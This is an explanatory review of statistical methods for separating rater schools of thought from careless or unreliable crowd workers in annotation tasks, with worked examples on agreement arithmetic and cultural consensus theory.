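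A difference between conservative and liberal workers could also be one of strictness, which in entity annotation means how readily they mark words. The words that conservative workers leave out can help show whether it is. If they mark every company and city but never a nationality, they probably think the category excludes nationalities. If they leave out some companies, some cities and some nationalities, they may just need more convincing before they mark anything, or they may be overlooking words.

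Kairam and Heer used principal component analysis to plot the workers in two dimensions, and added the expert labels as one more point. In each dataset, no single cluster surrounded the expert point, and the subgroups differed from it in systematic ways. Reducing the labels to two dimensions can shrink the distance between points but can't increase it, so a gap between a worker and the experts on the plot reflects a real difference in their labels.

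This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify good workers by finding the group that labels like the experts. It also suggests that the experts read the definition in a way that no group of workers fully shared. But oversights could explain part of the gap. Suppose a text contains 100 entities and the experts mark all of them, while every worker accepts the experts' definition but misses between 10 and 30 entities through inattention. The workers' cluster will then be to one side of the expert point because they all marked too few entities, even though everyone reads the definition in the same way.

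Inattention is a less plausible explanation for extra marks than for missing ones, because a worker has to act to add a mark. So a group that regularly marks words the experts left unmarked is better evidence of a different interpretation than a group that marks too few. It isn't conclusive, because workers can also share a wrong idea of what the requester wants.

Kairam and Heer discussed several ways to use crowd-parting to improve the quality and efficiency of annotation. For example, a requester could use the groups to find the part of a definition that needs rewriting, but would first have to look at what each group had marked.

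### Sorting a worker's errors

Nguyen, Lease and Wallace (2019), in *Explainable Modeling of Annotations in Crowdsourcing*, proposed an automated way to explain why crowd workers make mistakes in entity annotation. Their model takes one worker at a time and clusters the words that this worker labelled. It doesn't group the workers themselves, although the abstract mentions "worker clustering".

One worker's missed entities formed three clusters. The first contained words with punctuation, such as "S&P" and "O'Donnell", and the second contained words in capitals, such as "BNP" and "GMT". The largest consisted mostly of nationality words, such as "French" and "Korean", but also included "Adrian" and "Classic". The model had information about each word's capital letters, punctuation, numbers and part of speech, but not its meaning, so "nationalities" is a person's description of the cluster.

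The model extends Dawid and Skene's, which gives every worker a table of error rates. Nguyen and colleagues simplified the task to two labels, so that each word either belongs to an entity or doesn't. If T is a word's true label, worker j gives it label l with probability M_j[T, l], where M_j is that worker's table. Each label then falls into one of four categories:

- a true positive, where the worker marked an entity
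- a true negative, where the worker correctly left a word unmarked
- a false positive, where the worker marked a word that isn't an entity
- a false negative, where the worker missed an entity.

Within each category, the model sorts the worker's words into three clusters by their features. The researchers chose three for simplicity. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the true labels, the error rates and the clusters together, repeatedly updating each using the others. Estimating the true labels first and then clustering would be simpler, but it would treat a label with 51% certainty like one with almost 100%.

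A worker's habits affect how much a label counts. Suppose a worker misses 20% of entities and correctly leaves 95% of other words unmarked. If this worker leaves a word unmarked, the odds favour "not an entity" by 0.95 to 0.20, or almost five to one, before we consider anyone else's label. Now suppose the word is an adjective, and adjectives make up 90% of the entities this worker misses but only 10% of the words the worker correctly leaves unmarked. The odds are then 0.20 × 0.90 to 0.95 × 0.10 in favour of "entity", or nearly two to one.

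This adjustment makes sense if the worker overlooks adjectives. But if the worker has decided that nationality words aren't entities, the more consistently they leave them unmarked, the more the omissions look like a pattern of error, and the less each one counts as evidence about the true label. Which workers appear to make errors also depends on what the majority does, even if nobody's understanding of the task changes. If most workers mark "French", those who don't will have a cluster of false negatives, whereas if most leave it unmarked, those who mark it will have a cluster of false positives.

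### Did the error clusters help anyone?

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the model on existing crowd labels for 37,660 words of text that also had expert labels. They used the expert labels to sort each worker's labels into the four categories, then clustered the words in each category to create the target clusters. They measured how well the model reproduced these clusters without the expert labels, using F1 over pairs of words, which penalises both wrongly grouping a pair and wrongly separating one.

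| Amount of text | Estimate true labels, then cluster | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 words | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| First 10,000 words | 86.1 | 88.0 |
| All words | 85.3 | 87.6 |

The joint model did slightly better each time, and all three differences were statistically significant. The significance tests compared 100 random runs of the clustering on the same data, so they mainly rule out a lucky run and don't show that the advantage would carry over to other workers or texts. The target came from the same type of clustering, so a high score means that the model found nearly the clusters it would have found with expert labels. It doesn't show whether either set of clusters matches the workers' reasons for their choices.

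The second test was closer to that question. Nguyen and colleagues asked 111 people on Mechanical Turk to predict a worker's mistakes. One group saw a list of 12 items the worker had labelled correctly and 12 the worker had got wrong. The other group saw three clusters of correct items and three of mistakes, with each cluster's size, four examples from it, and the features most of its items shared. Everyone then had to say which item in each of several pairs the worker had got wrong. Over 1,335 answers, accuracy was 51.8% with the list and 61.6% with the clusters, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.0417).

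The list was about as useful as guessing at random, and the clusters were somewhat better. Preliminary experiments had suggested that the task was very difficult, so the researchers used only the "easiest" eight workers and five questions for each. They selected these with a classifier that predicted mistakes from the same kinds of word features that the model used. This favoured cases where the features were informative, and only the cluster group saw a summary of those features, so some of the improvement might come from the summary rather than the clustering. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not generalise beyond the easiest cases, that some clusters are hard to interpret, and that workers may have more complicated reasons than can be learned from the data.

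### Valid interpretations or mistakes?

The nationality cluster is a good test of the two vocabularies. Nguyen and colleagues describe entity annotation as identifying things such as the names of people, locations and organisations. "French" isn't obviously any of these, so a worker with only that description could reasonably leave it unmarked. If the instructions told workers to include nationalities, the same labels would be a mistake.

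Clustering can't show whether a group's interpretation is valid or mistaken, because people who have misunderstood an instruction in the same way also form a cluster. The two entity studies differ mostly in what they assumed about the expert labels. Kairam and Heer plotted the experts alongside the workers and could then describe several interpretations, including the experts'. Nguyen and colleagues used the expert labels as the correct answers in their evaluation, and their model assumes one true label per word. Under that assumption, every departure is an error, however well a worker could defend it. The labels alone don't justify calling one paper's patterns valid and the other's mistaken. That requires comparing what the workers marked with what the instructions asked for, and a later section discusses how to do this.

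A dataset can contain both errors and acceptable variation. *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* argues that some items have only one acceptable answer and some divergent annotations are of unacceptable quality, but that there is a class of acceptable variation between the two. On this view, a worker could be mistaken about "Siemens" and within the acceptable range on "French", so a single verdict on the worker's cluster would be wrong about one of them.

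The choice of term may not matter much to someone who only wants clearer instructions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that requesters use the clusters to revise instructions or send workers feedback, and a requester who discovered two valid readings would probably revise the instructions too. The term matters more when requesters decide whose work to accept. *Revolt* (2017), which proposed a collaborative way for crowd workers to label data, warns that workers interpret incomplete or ambiguous guidelines differently. Screening out poor workers doesn't solve this problem and can lead requesters to reject honest work.

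Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three studies with new raters. Later work such as *Beyond Majority Voting* also groups raters by agreement, but on other tasks, so it doesn't test whether new raters would split the same way over the same tweets or the same senses of "show".

Having raters discuss their disagreements can reveal more than their labels do. Schaekermann and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether texts were sarcastic, or whether they expressed a particular relation, and then put workers who disagreed into groups of three, with one dissenter in each. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose one of the two original labels or declared the case "irresolvable". Whether a group could resolve a case depended partly on why its members had first disagreed and partly on the amount and quality of their discussion. A worker who overlooked a detail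 has a good reason to change the label once somebody points it out, but one who holds a different definition may not. People also give in to a majority or to a persistent colleague, so a changed label is only moderate evidence that the first one was a mistake.

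## Can a statistical model separate schools of thought from unreliable workers?

In the text-annotation studies, people decided whether a group of workers had read the instructions differently or got them wrong. Researchers studying image labels have tried to use a statistical model for part of that judgment. Models like Dawid and Skene's count minority views as errors, so in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) tried to score workers without assuming a single correct answer. They use "schools of thought" to mean the several reasonable answers that workers may group around.

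The model is fairly good at finding people who answer at random. It is much worse at recognising a small group with a consistent view, because it measures reliability by how many other people gave a similar answer.

### Reliability as group size

Tian and Zhu assume that a worker who agrees with many others on most tasks is reliable. They also assume that a task is clear if its answers form a few tight clusters, and confusing or subjective if they form many small ones.

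Tian and Zhu acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. The first fails if all the workers collude to cheat, or if a task is so hard that most people are misled towards the same wrong answer. They still consider this assumption mild, since anyone who asks a crowd for information already trusts the majority to some extent. The second fails when a confusing task allows only a few answers. A single yes/no question can't produce more than two clusters, however confused the workers are. They suggest combining several questions into one task. Twelve yes/no questions have 4,096 possible sets of answers, so two people who answer at random will almost never match.

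The calculation starts with pairs of workers. For each task, the model takes the squared distance D between two workers' answers, which for yes/no questions is again the number on which they differ. It converts this distance into a link probability, the probability that the two workers belong to the same group:

P(same group) = 1 / (1 + exp(βD + β₀)).

The values of β and β₀ depend on the number of questions, how much answers vary within and between groups, and how readily the model creates new groups. The formula comes from a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. With the settings Tian and Zhu used for some of their plots, two workers with identical answers to twelve questions have a link probability of 0.79. The probability falls to 0.46 if they differ on three, 0.15 if they differ on six and 0.01 if they differ on all twelve.

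Adding up a worker's link probabilities with everyone, and counting the worker as 1, gives the expected size of that worker's group. The model never has to decide who is in which group. It puts the expected sizes in a table with one row per worker and one column per task, then looks for a number λ for each worker and a number μ for each task so that

expected group size ≈ λ × μ.

Tian and Zhu call λ the worker's reliability and μ the task's clarity. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the values that best fit the table.

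An invented example shows what λ measures. Ten workers do two tasks. On both, the same six people give one answer, the same three give another, and one careless person gives an answer that nobody else gave. If the model identifies these groups perfectly, the table looks like this:

| Workers | Group size, task 1 | Group size, task 2 | Relative reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in the majority | 6 | 6 | 6 |
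| Three in the minority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One careless worker | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model fits the data perfectly, yet its reliability score for the minority workers is half the majority's, although they were just as consistent. The gap depends on the choice of tasks. If the minority agrees with the majority on one of the two tasks, so that nine people give the same answer, the minority's score is only about 14% below the majority's, while the careless worker's is 87% below.

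The table also leaves out who was in each group. Suppose one worker shares a minority answer with the same two colleagues on both tasks, and another does so with a different pair each time. Both have group sizes of 3 and 3, so they get the same score, but only the first worker's record suggests a lasting school. The model forms new groups for each task and cannot follow a school from one task to the next. Tian and Zhu mention that a task may be clear to one subgroup of workers and unclear to others, but leave this for future work.

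### Nine tasks about pictures

Tian and Zhu tested the model with 402 workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom completed nine tasks. In three tasks, workers chose which of twelve images contained sky, a building or a computer. In two, they picked the six most beautiful of twelve images. In the other four, they counted the objects in a single image. The model gave these clarity scores:

| Task | Clarity |
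|---|---|
| Count 5 humans | 69.4 |
| Find sky | 52.3 |
| Find buildings | 52.0 |
| Count 8 animals huddled together | 34.8 |
| Find computers | 28.1 |
| Count 65 small human-like drawings | 13.9 |
| Pick beautiful images, first set | 12.4 |
| Pick beautiful images, second set | 11.8 |
| Count 27 apples, partly hidden in a tree | 10.2 |

Even the sky task divided people. A large group thought that outer space seen from the Moon wasn't sky, or that the glowing blue ceiling of an ice cave was. This looks like a disagreement about what "sky" means. The number of apples in a picture doesn't depend on taste, yet counting them scored lower for clarity than choosing beautiful pictures. Low clarity can therefore mean that a question has several reasonable answers or that its one answer is hard to find.

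Tian and Zhu report that reliability and clarity together explain 73% of the table of group sizes. But a table of the same shape filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would score a little over 50% on their measure, because one factor can capture the fact that all the numbers are positive. Some of the real table's improvement over random numbers comes from the large differences between tasks, which would exist even if every worker were equally reliable.

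A test across tasks is better evidence that λ measures something about the workers. Tian and Zhu estimated reliability from the five image-selection tasks alone. On the four counting tasks, they then compared the spread of answers among the most reliable workers with the spread among an equal number of the least reliable, using groups of 10 to 50 people. In most comparisons, the reliable workers' counts were closer together. The least reliable workers disagreed with one another as well as with the majority, so most of them were probably careless or poor at the tasks. A few members of a consistent minority could still be among them without affecting this result much.

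### The workers who saw no humans

The picture of 65 human-like drawings is the most useful case for separating a school of thought from careless workers. Tian and Zhu report that the most common answer was 65, but that a small group answered zero, "presumably thinking those drawings are not humans".

They used the picture to compare methods for recovering the correct counts. Their own method combined the answers of the most reliable workers. One of the other methods was a model that Welinder, Branson and colleagues had published two years earlier in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*. It represents each image by one or more hidden features.

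| Method | Drawings | Humans | Animals | Apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zhu, ten most reliable workers | 65 | 5 | 8 | 26 |
| Mean of all workers | 53.7 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 22.9 |
| Median of all workers | 60 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Earlier method that estimates each worker's precision | 56 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Welinder and colleagues, one hidden feature | 63.7 | 5 | 8 | 25.96 |
| Welinder and colleagues, three hidden features | 65.01 | 5 | 8 | 25.48 |
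| Researchers' own count | 65 | 5 | 8 | 27 |

Tian and Zhu's method came closest overall, but the test used only four pictures and the simplest alternatives were easy to beat. One worker counted 725 animals, and that answer alone explains almost all of the error in the mean for that picture. The comparison also doesn't include the most common answer as a baseline, which would have given 65 for the drawings.

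The results for the model with one hidden feature show how ten of the people who answered zero did on the other counts. The model's search starts from random values, and the table gives the average over 50 starts. Most starts led to 65, 5, 8 and 26. A bad start led to 0, 5, 8 and 24.05, because the model then treated the people who answered zero as the most reliable. One bad start in 50 would produce exactly the averages in the table. Since the first average in that run was zero, all ten of the workers it selected must have answered zero. These ten counted the humans and the animals correctly and were about as good with the apples as the median worker.

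Their zeros therefore more likely came from thinking that a drawing of a person isn't a human than from carelessness. Zero was the quickest answer to a picture that was tedious to count, but people trying to save effort would hardly have counted apples hidden among branches so well.

Tian and Zhu's model always ranks the workers who answered 65 above those who answered zero, because the first group is larger, and they present this as an advantage. It helps a requester who wants the drawings counted. But the correct answer of 65 comes from the researchers, who counted drawings as humans. The model rates the workers who answered zero as less reliable because they read the word differently. Tian and Zhu objected to earlier models for much the same reason, and though their own model no longer needs the correct answer, it still penalises the minority.

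### A separate rule for each worker

The model of Welinder and colleagues has a better way to represent a minority reading. It places every image at a point x in a space of hidden features, which might correspond to colour or the length of a bird's neck. Each worker has a set of weights w for these features, a threshold τ and a noise level σ. The probability that the worker answers "yes" is

P(yes) = Φ((w · x − τ) / σ),

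where w · x is the weighted sum of the features and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With two features, each worker's rule is a straight line that divides the images into "yes" and "no".

The three quantities correspond roughly to three explanations for disagreement. Workers who read a question differently may give weight to different features. Strict and lenient workers have different thresholds. Careless workers have high noise, so their answers depend less on the image. The model estimates these quantities and the positions of the images from the labels.

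Welinder and colleagues tested whether the model could recover groups they had created. They showed workers 200 pictures of "greebles", artificial figures that vary in height and colour, and asked them to sort the figures into two classes. They told some workers that the classes differed in height and others that they differed in colour. The figures in one class tended to be both taller and greener, so the two rules usually gave the same answer. Given how the researchers generated the figures, two workers from different groups who followed their instructions perfectly would have disagreed on only about 19% of the pictures. The rules the model estimated for the workers still formed two clusters, which matched the instructions the workers had received.

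This is much stronger evidence than a plot of groups whose origin nobody knows. It shows that labels alone can reveal two rules when raters do follow two rules and each picture has twenty labels. But height and colour are easy to see, and the model may do less well with readings of a written provision, which can depend on a combination of conditions that a straight line cannot represent.

The experiment also produced an unplanned group. The colour instructions were ambiguous, and a few workers gave the opposite of the intended label. Welinder and colleagues call these workers "adversarial" but attribute the inverted labels to confusion over the wording. The model reversed the sign of their weights, so it could still use their labels. An approach based on group size would have rated the workers as unreliable.

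The origin of the groups is less certain with real photographs. Welinder and colleagues asked workers whether they could see a duck in each of 240 images, which included 50 of each of two duck species, 50 of Canada geese and 50 of red-necked grebes. The workers' lines fell roughly into three clusters. One group accepted only ducks, another accepted ducks and grebes, and the third also accepted geese. The model labeled 75.4% of the images correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting.

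The third group may have used "duck" loosely for any similar waterbird, or may not have known what a goose looks like. The groups are also nested, with each accepting everything the previous one did plus one more kind of bird. The same pattern would appear if the three groups differed only in how closely a bird had to resemble a duck. The weights describe which images a worker accepts, and workers can have the same weights for different reasons.

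### Groups of workers who make the same errors

Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, also grouped workers, but did so to better estimate how often each one errs. Many crowd workers label too few items for a reliable individual estimate. The model assumes that workers belong to a small number of communities whose members have similar confusion matrices, which are tables of error rates like those in Dawid and Skene's model. Estimates for a worker who has labelled only five items can then also draw on labels from workers who seem similar. The number of communities is the one that best accounts for the labels.

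In one dataset, workers compared two pages of search results and said which was better or that they had no preference. The model found four communities. It classified 4% of workers as accurate and 15% as mostly accurate. Another 47% mostly chose a side, and 34% almost always answered "no preference". Venanzi and colleagues call the last two communities biased.

That puts 81% of the workers in a biased community, but "bias" here could mean different things. Some workers may say "no preference" only when two pages are equally good, while others may say it unless one page is clearly better. Others may click the middle option every time to get paid without reading anything. A confusion matrix can't distinguish these cases, because it treats all items with the same true label alike.

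The first medical example, with six raters and six responses, shows how much this loses. If the model takes reading A as the truth, the raters who hold reading B mislabel two of the three complying responses and two of the three violations. A careless rater who gives the wrong label at random two thirds of the time would have the same confusion matrix on average, so the model would put that rater in the same community as the raters who hold reading B. The model would also treat a violation label from a rater who holds reading B as two-to-one evidence that the response complies, even for item 5, which is a violation under both readings.

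The communities do help with the task Venanzi and colleagues designed them for. When labels were scarce, their model recovered expert labels more accurately than its rivals, by up to 8.4% on the search data. With all the labels for the expert-checked items, it was more accurate than its closest rival on two of four datasets and less accurate on the other two. Venanzi and colleagues also checked the communities by running k-means on confusion matrices from a simpler model, and found similar groups. But that check used the same labels and the same number of groups, so it gives little evidence of why the workers differed.

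### Is a question hard, or does it have several answers?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2018) addressed the problem with the apples and the beautiful pictures in *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*. They criticise Tian and Zhu for combining difficulty and subjectivity in one score, and for requiring every worker to answer every question, which is unrealistic.

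Their model produces an answer in two stages. First, the worker has a "subjective truth", the answer that seems correct given the worker's preferences and the features of the question. Then the worker may fail to give that answer. If e is the worker's expertise and d is the question's difficulty, the probability of giving it is

1 / (1 + exp(−(e − d))).

This is 50% when expertise equals difficulty and about 88% when expertise is 2 points higher. In this model, a worker can have an unusual preference and still be highly expert, which Tian and Zhu's single reliability score can't represent.

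But Jin and colleagues found that either stage alone could explain the data. When workers disagree on a question, each may be accurately reporting a different subjective truth, or they may share one truth and make many errors. To prevent the model from giving every worker a personal truth, Jin and colleagues limited workers to a small set of shared preferences. The labels help determine how many preferences to use, but how the model separates error from opinion depends partly on this restriction.

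Jin and colleagues chose the number of preferences by hiding one answer from each worker and testing how well the model predicted it. On four tasks they considered objective, the model predicted better with one preference than with two. On all ten partly subjective tasks, it predicted better with two than with one, by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points, and adding a third never helped. The consistency across tasks is encouraging, but several of the differences are tiny, and Jin and colleagues had to set the model's other parameters carefully to recover the right number of preferences.

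Two of Jin and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier papers, and the conflicts show how much the conclusion depends on the model. The first is over the duck photographs, where Welinder and colleagues saw at least three groups of workers and treated those who accepted geese as having a view of their own. Jin and colleagues counted the task as objective and concluded that all the workers perceived the correct answers in the same way, which makes accepting geese an error. Their evidence was that a model with one preference was 84.3% accurate, against 83.9% for a model with two.

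The second conflict is over a picture of an extraterrestrial sky. Jin and colleagues reanalysed the images from Tian and Zhu and estimated that this one was hard but not very subjective. They comment that experts can recognise it as sky, while novices struggle to. Tian and Zhu used what is probably the same picture, a view from the Moon, to illustrate a school of thought. Whether black space above the Moon counts as "sky" depends on how the word is defined, and neither model includes a definition.

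Jin and colleagues also asked five people to rank the 60 images by difficulty and by subjectivity. The model's estimates correlated strongly with both rankings, so they match to some extent what people mean by "difficult" and "subjective". The five people agreed on their final rankings through discussion and majority vote, and they may have shared the researchers' ideas about which questions had one right answer.

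When the model finds several groups, someone still has to choose whose answer to use. Jin and colleagues describe using either the answer of the largest group or that of the group with the highest average expertise. They chose the largest group because they expected the reference answers in their fairly simple tasks to be mainstream opinions, but they note that the other option might be more useful for finding a minority of experts. A requester could apply that option to the people who counted no humans. However, expertise is also estimated from the labels, and a high estimate doesn't establish that a minority's reading fits the instructions.

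### Recent successors

Later work has often either found groups of raters or estimated carelessness, but not both. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters by agreement and does not separately estimate carelessness. NUTMEG, a 2025 model by Ivey and colleagues, does estimate it, but the user has to supply the groups. In NUTMEG, each group has its own true label for every item. The model treats any departure from that label as "spamming" and estimates how often each rater spams.

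NUTMEG was tested on simulated data with 150 raters, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items had five labels. As the two groups disagreed on more items, models that assume one true label per item became worse at recovering the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of rater reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label. Knowing the groups therefore makes it much easier to distinguish unreliable raters from reliable ones who hold the minority view.

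Sparse labels remained a problem, as Xu and Jurgens say they can be for this family of models. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items would have no label from the minority. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little, and spam made the error worse. Someone using it to find out whether two groups read a provision differently could mistake some carelessness for a difference in reading.

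The simulation also assumed that every rater was in the right group. Real datasets rarely record how raters understand a rule, and demographic groups may not match those differences in understanding. Ivey and colleagues suggest that users could instead group raters by their behaviour. The result would then depend on the clustering, and if a cluster consisted of careless raters, NUTMEG would estimate a true label for them too.

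## Can careless raters form a stable group?

NUTMEG would estimate a true label for a cluster of careless raters, so it matters whether such a cluster can form. That depends on whether the raters make the same errors. Careless raters whose errors are independent agree with one another less than they agree with careful raters. But raters who share a habit or a source of answers can agree almost perfectly without thinking about the rule, and their agreement looks just like that of an interpretive school.

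### What independent errors do to agreement

Suppose there are two labels and one answer key. One rater matches the key with probability a and another with probability b, and an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both match the key or both miss it, because there is only one wrong label to give:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

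2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The factor 2a − 1 is 0 for a rater who tosses a coin and 1 for a rater who always matches the key. A careful rater who matches the key 90% of the time has a factor of 0.8, and a careless rater who matches it 70% of the time has a factor of 0.4.

| Pair of raters | 2 × agreement − 1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters, same key | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 82% |
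| A careful and a careless rater | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 66% |
| Two careless raters | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 58% |

A careless rater therefore agrees more with careful raters than with other careless raters.

Suppose that some careful raters hold reading B, and that its key differs from reading A's on a quarter of the items. A careful rater with reading A and one with reading B agree on 82% of the uncontested items and 18% of the contested ones, or 66% overall, the same as a careful and a careless rater. Scoring everyone against reading A's key doesn't distinguish careful raters with reading B from careless ones either. A careful rater with reading B matches that key on 90% of the uncontested items and 10% of the contested ones, or 70% overall, the same as the careless rater.

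Agreement within the deviating group distinguishes raters who hold reading B from careless raters. Two raters with reading B agree 82% of the time, compared with 58% for two careless raters. Two raters with reading B also both depart from reading A's key more often, on 21% of items compared with 9% for two careless raters.

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, worked out this arithmetic for anthropologists, who often interview people about local beliefs without knowing the answers themselves. Their approach became known as cultural consensus theory. It assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently of one another, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Person i knows an answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses evenly among L options. Two people then match with probability

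DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L.

With two options, D is the same as 2a − 1, and the formula reduces to the one above.

Romney and colleagues tested the theory on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Estimates of D from the students' matches with one another correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the correct answers. They also published the matches among four of the students, two of whom had done well and two badly. These four scores are close to those of the invented raters, so they allow a small check of the arithmetic:

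| Pair | Correct answers out of 40 | Matches the formula predicts | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 36 and 36 | 32.8 | 34 |
| Strong and weak | 36 and 27 | 25.6 | 27 |
| Strong and weak | 36 and 27 | 25.6 | 25 |
| Strong and weak | 36 and 25 | 24.0 | 21 |
| Strong and weak | 36 and 25 | 24.0 | 23 |
| Both weak | 27 and 25 | 21.8 | 22 |

The weak students did not form a pair of their own. They matched on 22 of 40 questions, barely more than coin tosses would give. (Weak students aren't necessarily careless, but ignorance and inattention have the same effect here as long as the errors are independent.)

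The gap between 58% and 82% agreement is easy to miss when raters share few items. Two careless raters with ten items in common will agree on eight or more about 14% of the time. More answer options widen the gap because guesses match less often by chance. With five options, two people with D = 0.8 match 71% of the time, compared with 33% for two people with D = 0.4. Romney and colleagues found that about five true-or-false questions gave the same test–retest reliability as one open-ended question.

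An algorithm can put careless raters in one group even when their agreement with each other is low. In the earlier six-rater example, Ward's linkage merged two careless people who agreed on only half the items. K-means can do something similar on a much larger scale, because it compares each rater with the average of a group. If every label is coded 1 when it matches the key and 0 when it doesn't, the distances between raters stay the same. In large groups, the careful raters' average is then about 0.9 on each item and the careless raters' about 0.7. The expected squared distance per item from a careless rater to the careful average is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. To the careless average, it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The careless raters are therefore nearer to their own average than to the careful one, even though any two of them agree on little. With enough raters and items,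 k-means could return this group repeatedly, and its members' lack of a common key could be detected only from their internal agreement.

### Careless raters and second keys in the agreement table

With more than a few raters, it helps to put the corrected scores (2 × agreement − 1) for all pairs in one table. Here are two careful and two careless raters who share a key:

| | Careful 1 | Careful 2 | Careless 1 | Careless 2 |
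|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Careful 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Careless 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Careless 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

And here are four careful raters, two for each reading, when the readings differ on a quarter of the items:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
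| B1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The careless rows are exactly half the careful rows, so the table has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. This holds for any mixture of careful and careless raters under one key, because each cell is the product of two raters' factors. Carelessness shrinks a rater's row without changing its pattern. In the second table, the second key adds a new pattern. No multiple of A1's row gives B1's row, so the table has rank two.

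A rater compared with themselves agrees on everything, so each entry on the diagonal would be 1. The tables instead use the square of the rater's factor, called the shared variance, which is the part of the labelling that the key explains. With ones on the diagonal, even the first table would have a rank above one.

The two tables differ only in the bottom right corner, in the agreement between the two deviating raters. With one deviating rater, that evidence is missing. Romney and colleagues can estimate D without a key because three people already give three pairs, and therefore three equations for three unknowns. For a third rater,

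D₃² = (score of 1 with 3) × (score of 2 with 3) / (score of 1 with 2).

For two careful raters and a careless one, this is 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.16, so D₃ is 0.4, the correct value. If the third rater is careful but is the only person on the panel who holds reading B, all three scores are the same and the estimate is again 0.4. The theory's name for D is "cultural competence", but here D measures conformity. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the theory to language models, notes that its use in machine learning is still limited, and likewise defines competence as alignment with the group's consensus.

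In a real table, sampling error disturbs every cell, so the rank is never exactly one. Researchers therefore break the table into separate patterns, called factors, and compare their sizes, called eigenvalues. Romney and colleagues accept a single key if every person has a positive value on the largest factor, if that factor is several times as large as the second, and if the rest are small and shrink slowly. The students' answers met these criteria, with eigenvalues of 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96.

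Informants in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed hot or cold medicine. The contagion answers passed the test, with the first factor accounting for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. The hot and cold answers failed, because the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first factor.

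Romney and colleagues then asked whether the hot–cold answers contained two cultures. They separately analysed the 12 people with positive values on the first factor and found no single key there either, since the first two factors accounted for 24% and 22%. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine. They were right to check this, because a split into two camps means little unless the people in each camp agree. But they describe the test for only one half. Also, when two factors are nearly the same size, sampling error can mix them, so dividing people by their sign on the first factor could have put members of two real schools in the same half.

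### How small a split can the ratio miss?

Later researchers turned "several times as large" into a rule of thumb that one key is enough if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. We can use the invented schools to work out what this rule would detect.

If two schools each have n raters, all with the same factor D, and the schools' keys differ on a share c of the items, the corrected score is D² within a school and D²(1 − 2c) across schools. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) proved a similar result for continuous answers in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*. They showed that the correlation between two people's answers is the product of the first person's correlation with their own key, the second person's correlation with theirs, and the correlation between the two keys. If each key uses both labels equally often, the correlation between the keys is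 1 − 2c.

The table then has two factors. In one, all the raters are alike, and its eigenvalue is nD²(1 + (1 − 2c)). In the other, the schools are opposites, and its eigenvalue is nD²(1 − (1 − 2c)). Dividing the first by the second cancels n and D² and leaves

ratio = (1 − c) / c.

At c = 1/4 the ratio is exactly 3. If the two schools differ on less than a quarter of the items, the data appear to have a single key. Schools of unequal size are even harder to detect, as the last column shows for a panel split 80/20 between the two readings.

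| Share of items contested | Agreement across schools (raters 90% accurate) | Ratio, equal schools | Ratio, 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 19 | 31 |
| 10% | 76% | 9 | 15 |
| 25% | 66% | 3 | 6.2 |
| 40% | 56% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 4 |

The ratio for the 80–20 panel never falls below 3. When the two schools' readings differ on half the items, members of different schools agree only as often as chance predicts. The table then splits into two unrelated blocks, and the ratio is that of the group sizes, 80 to 20. When the readings differ on more than half the items, the ratio rises again, but the minority then has negative values on the first factor, which Romney and colleagues would notice. So if everyone is equally accurate and we ignore sampling error, a panel whose minority school has less than a quarter of the raters always passes the three-to-one rule, however often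 the two schools disagree. Anders and colleagues warn more generally that a second key may not appear as a second factor if it closely resembles the first or if few people hold it.

This seriously limits work on provisions, because two readings of the same clause usually agree on most ordinary cases. If a researcher samples items at random from everyday chatbot traffic, perhaps one in twenty will be contested, and even two equal schools will have a ratio of 19. Choosing more borderline items raises c and makes the split easier to see, but the researcher needs some idea of the rival readings to know which items are borderline.

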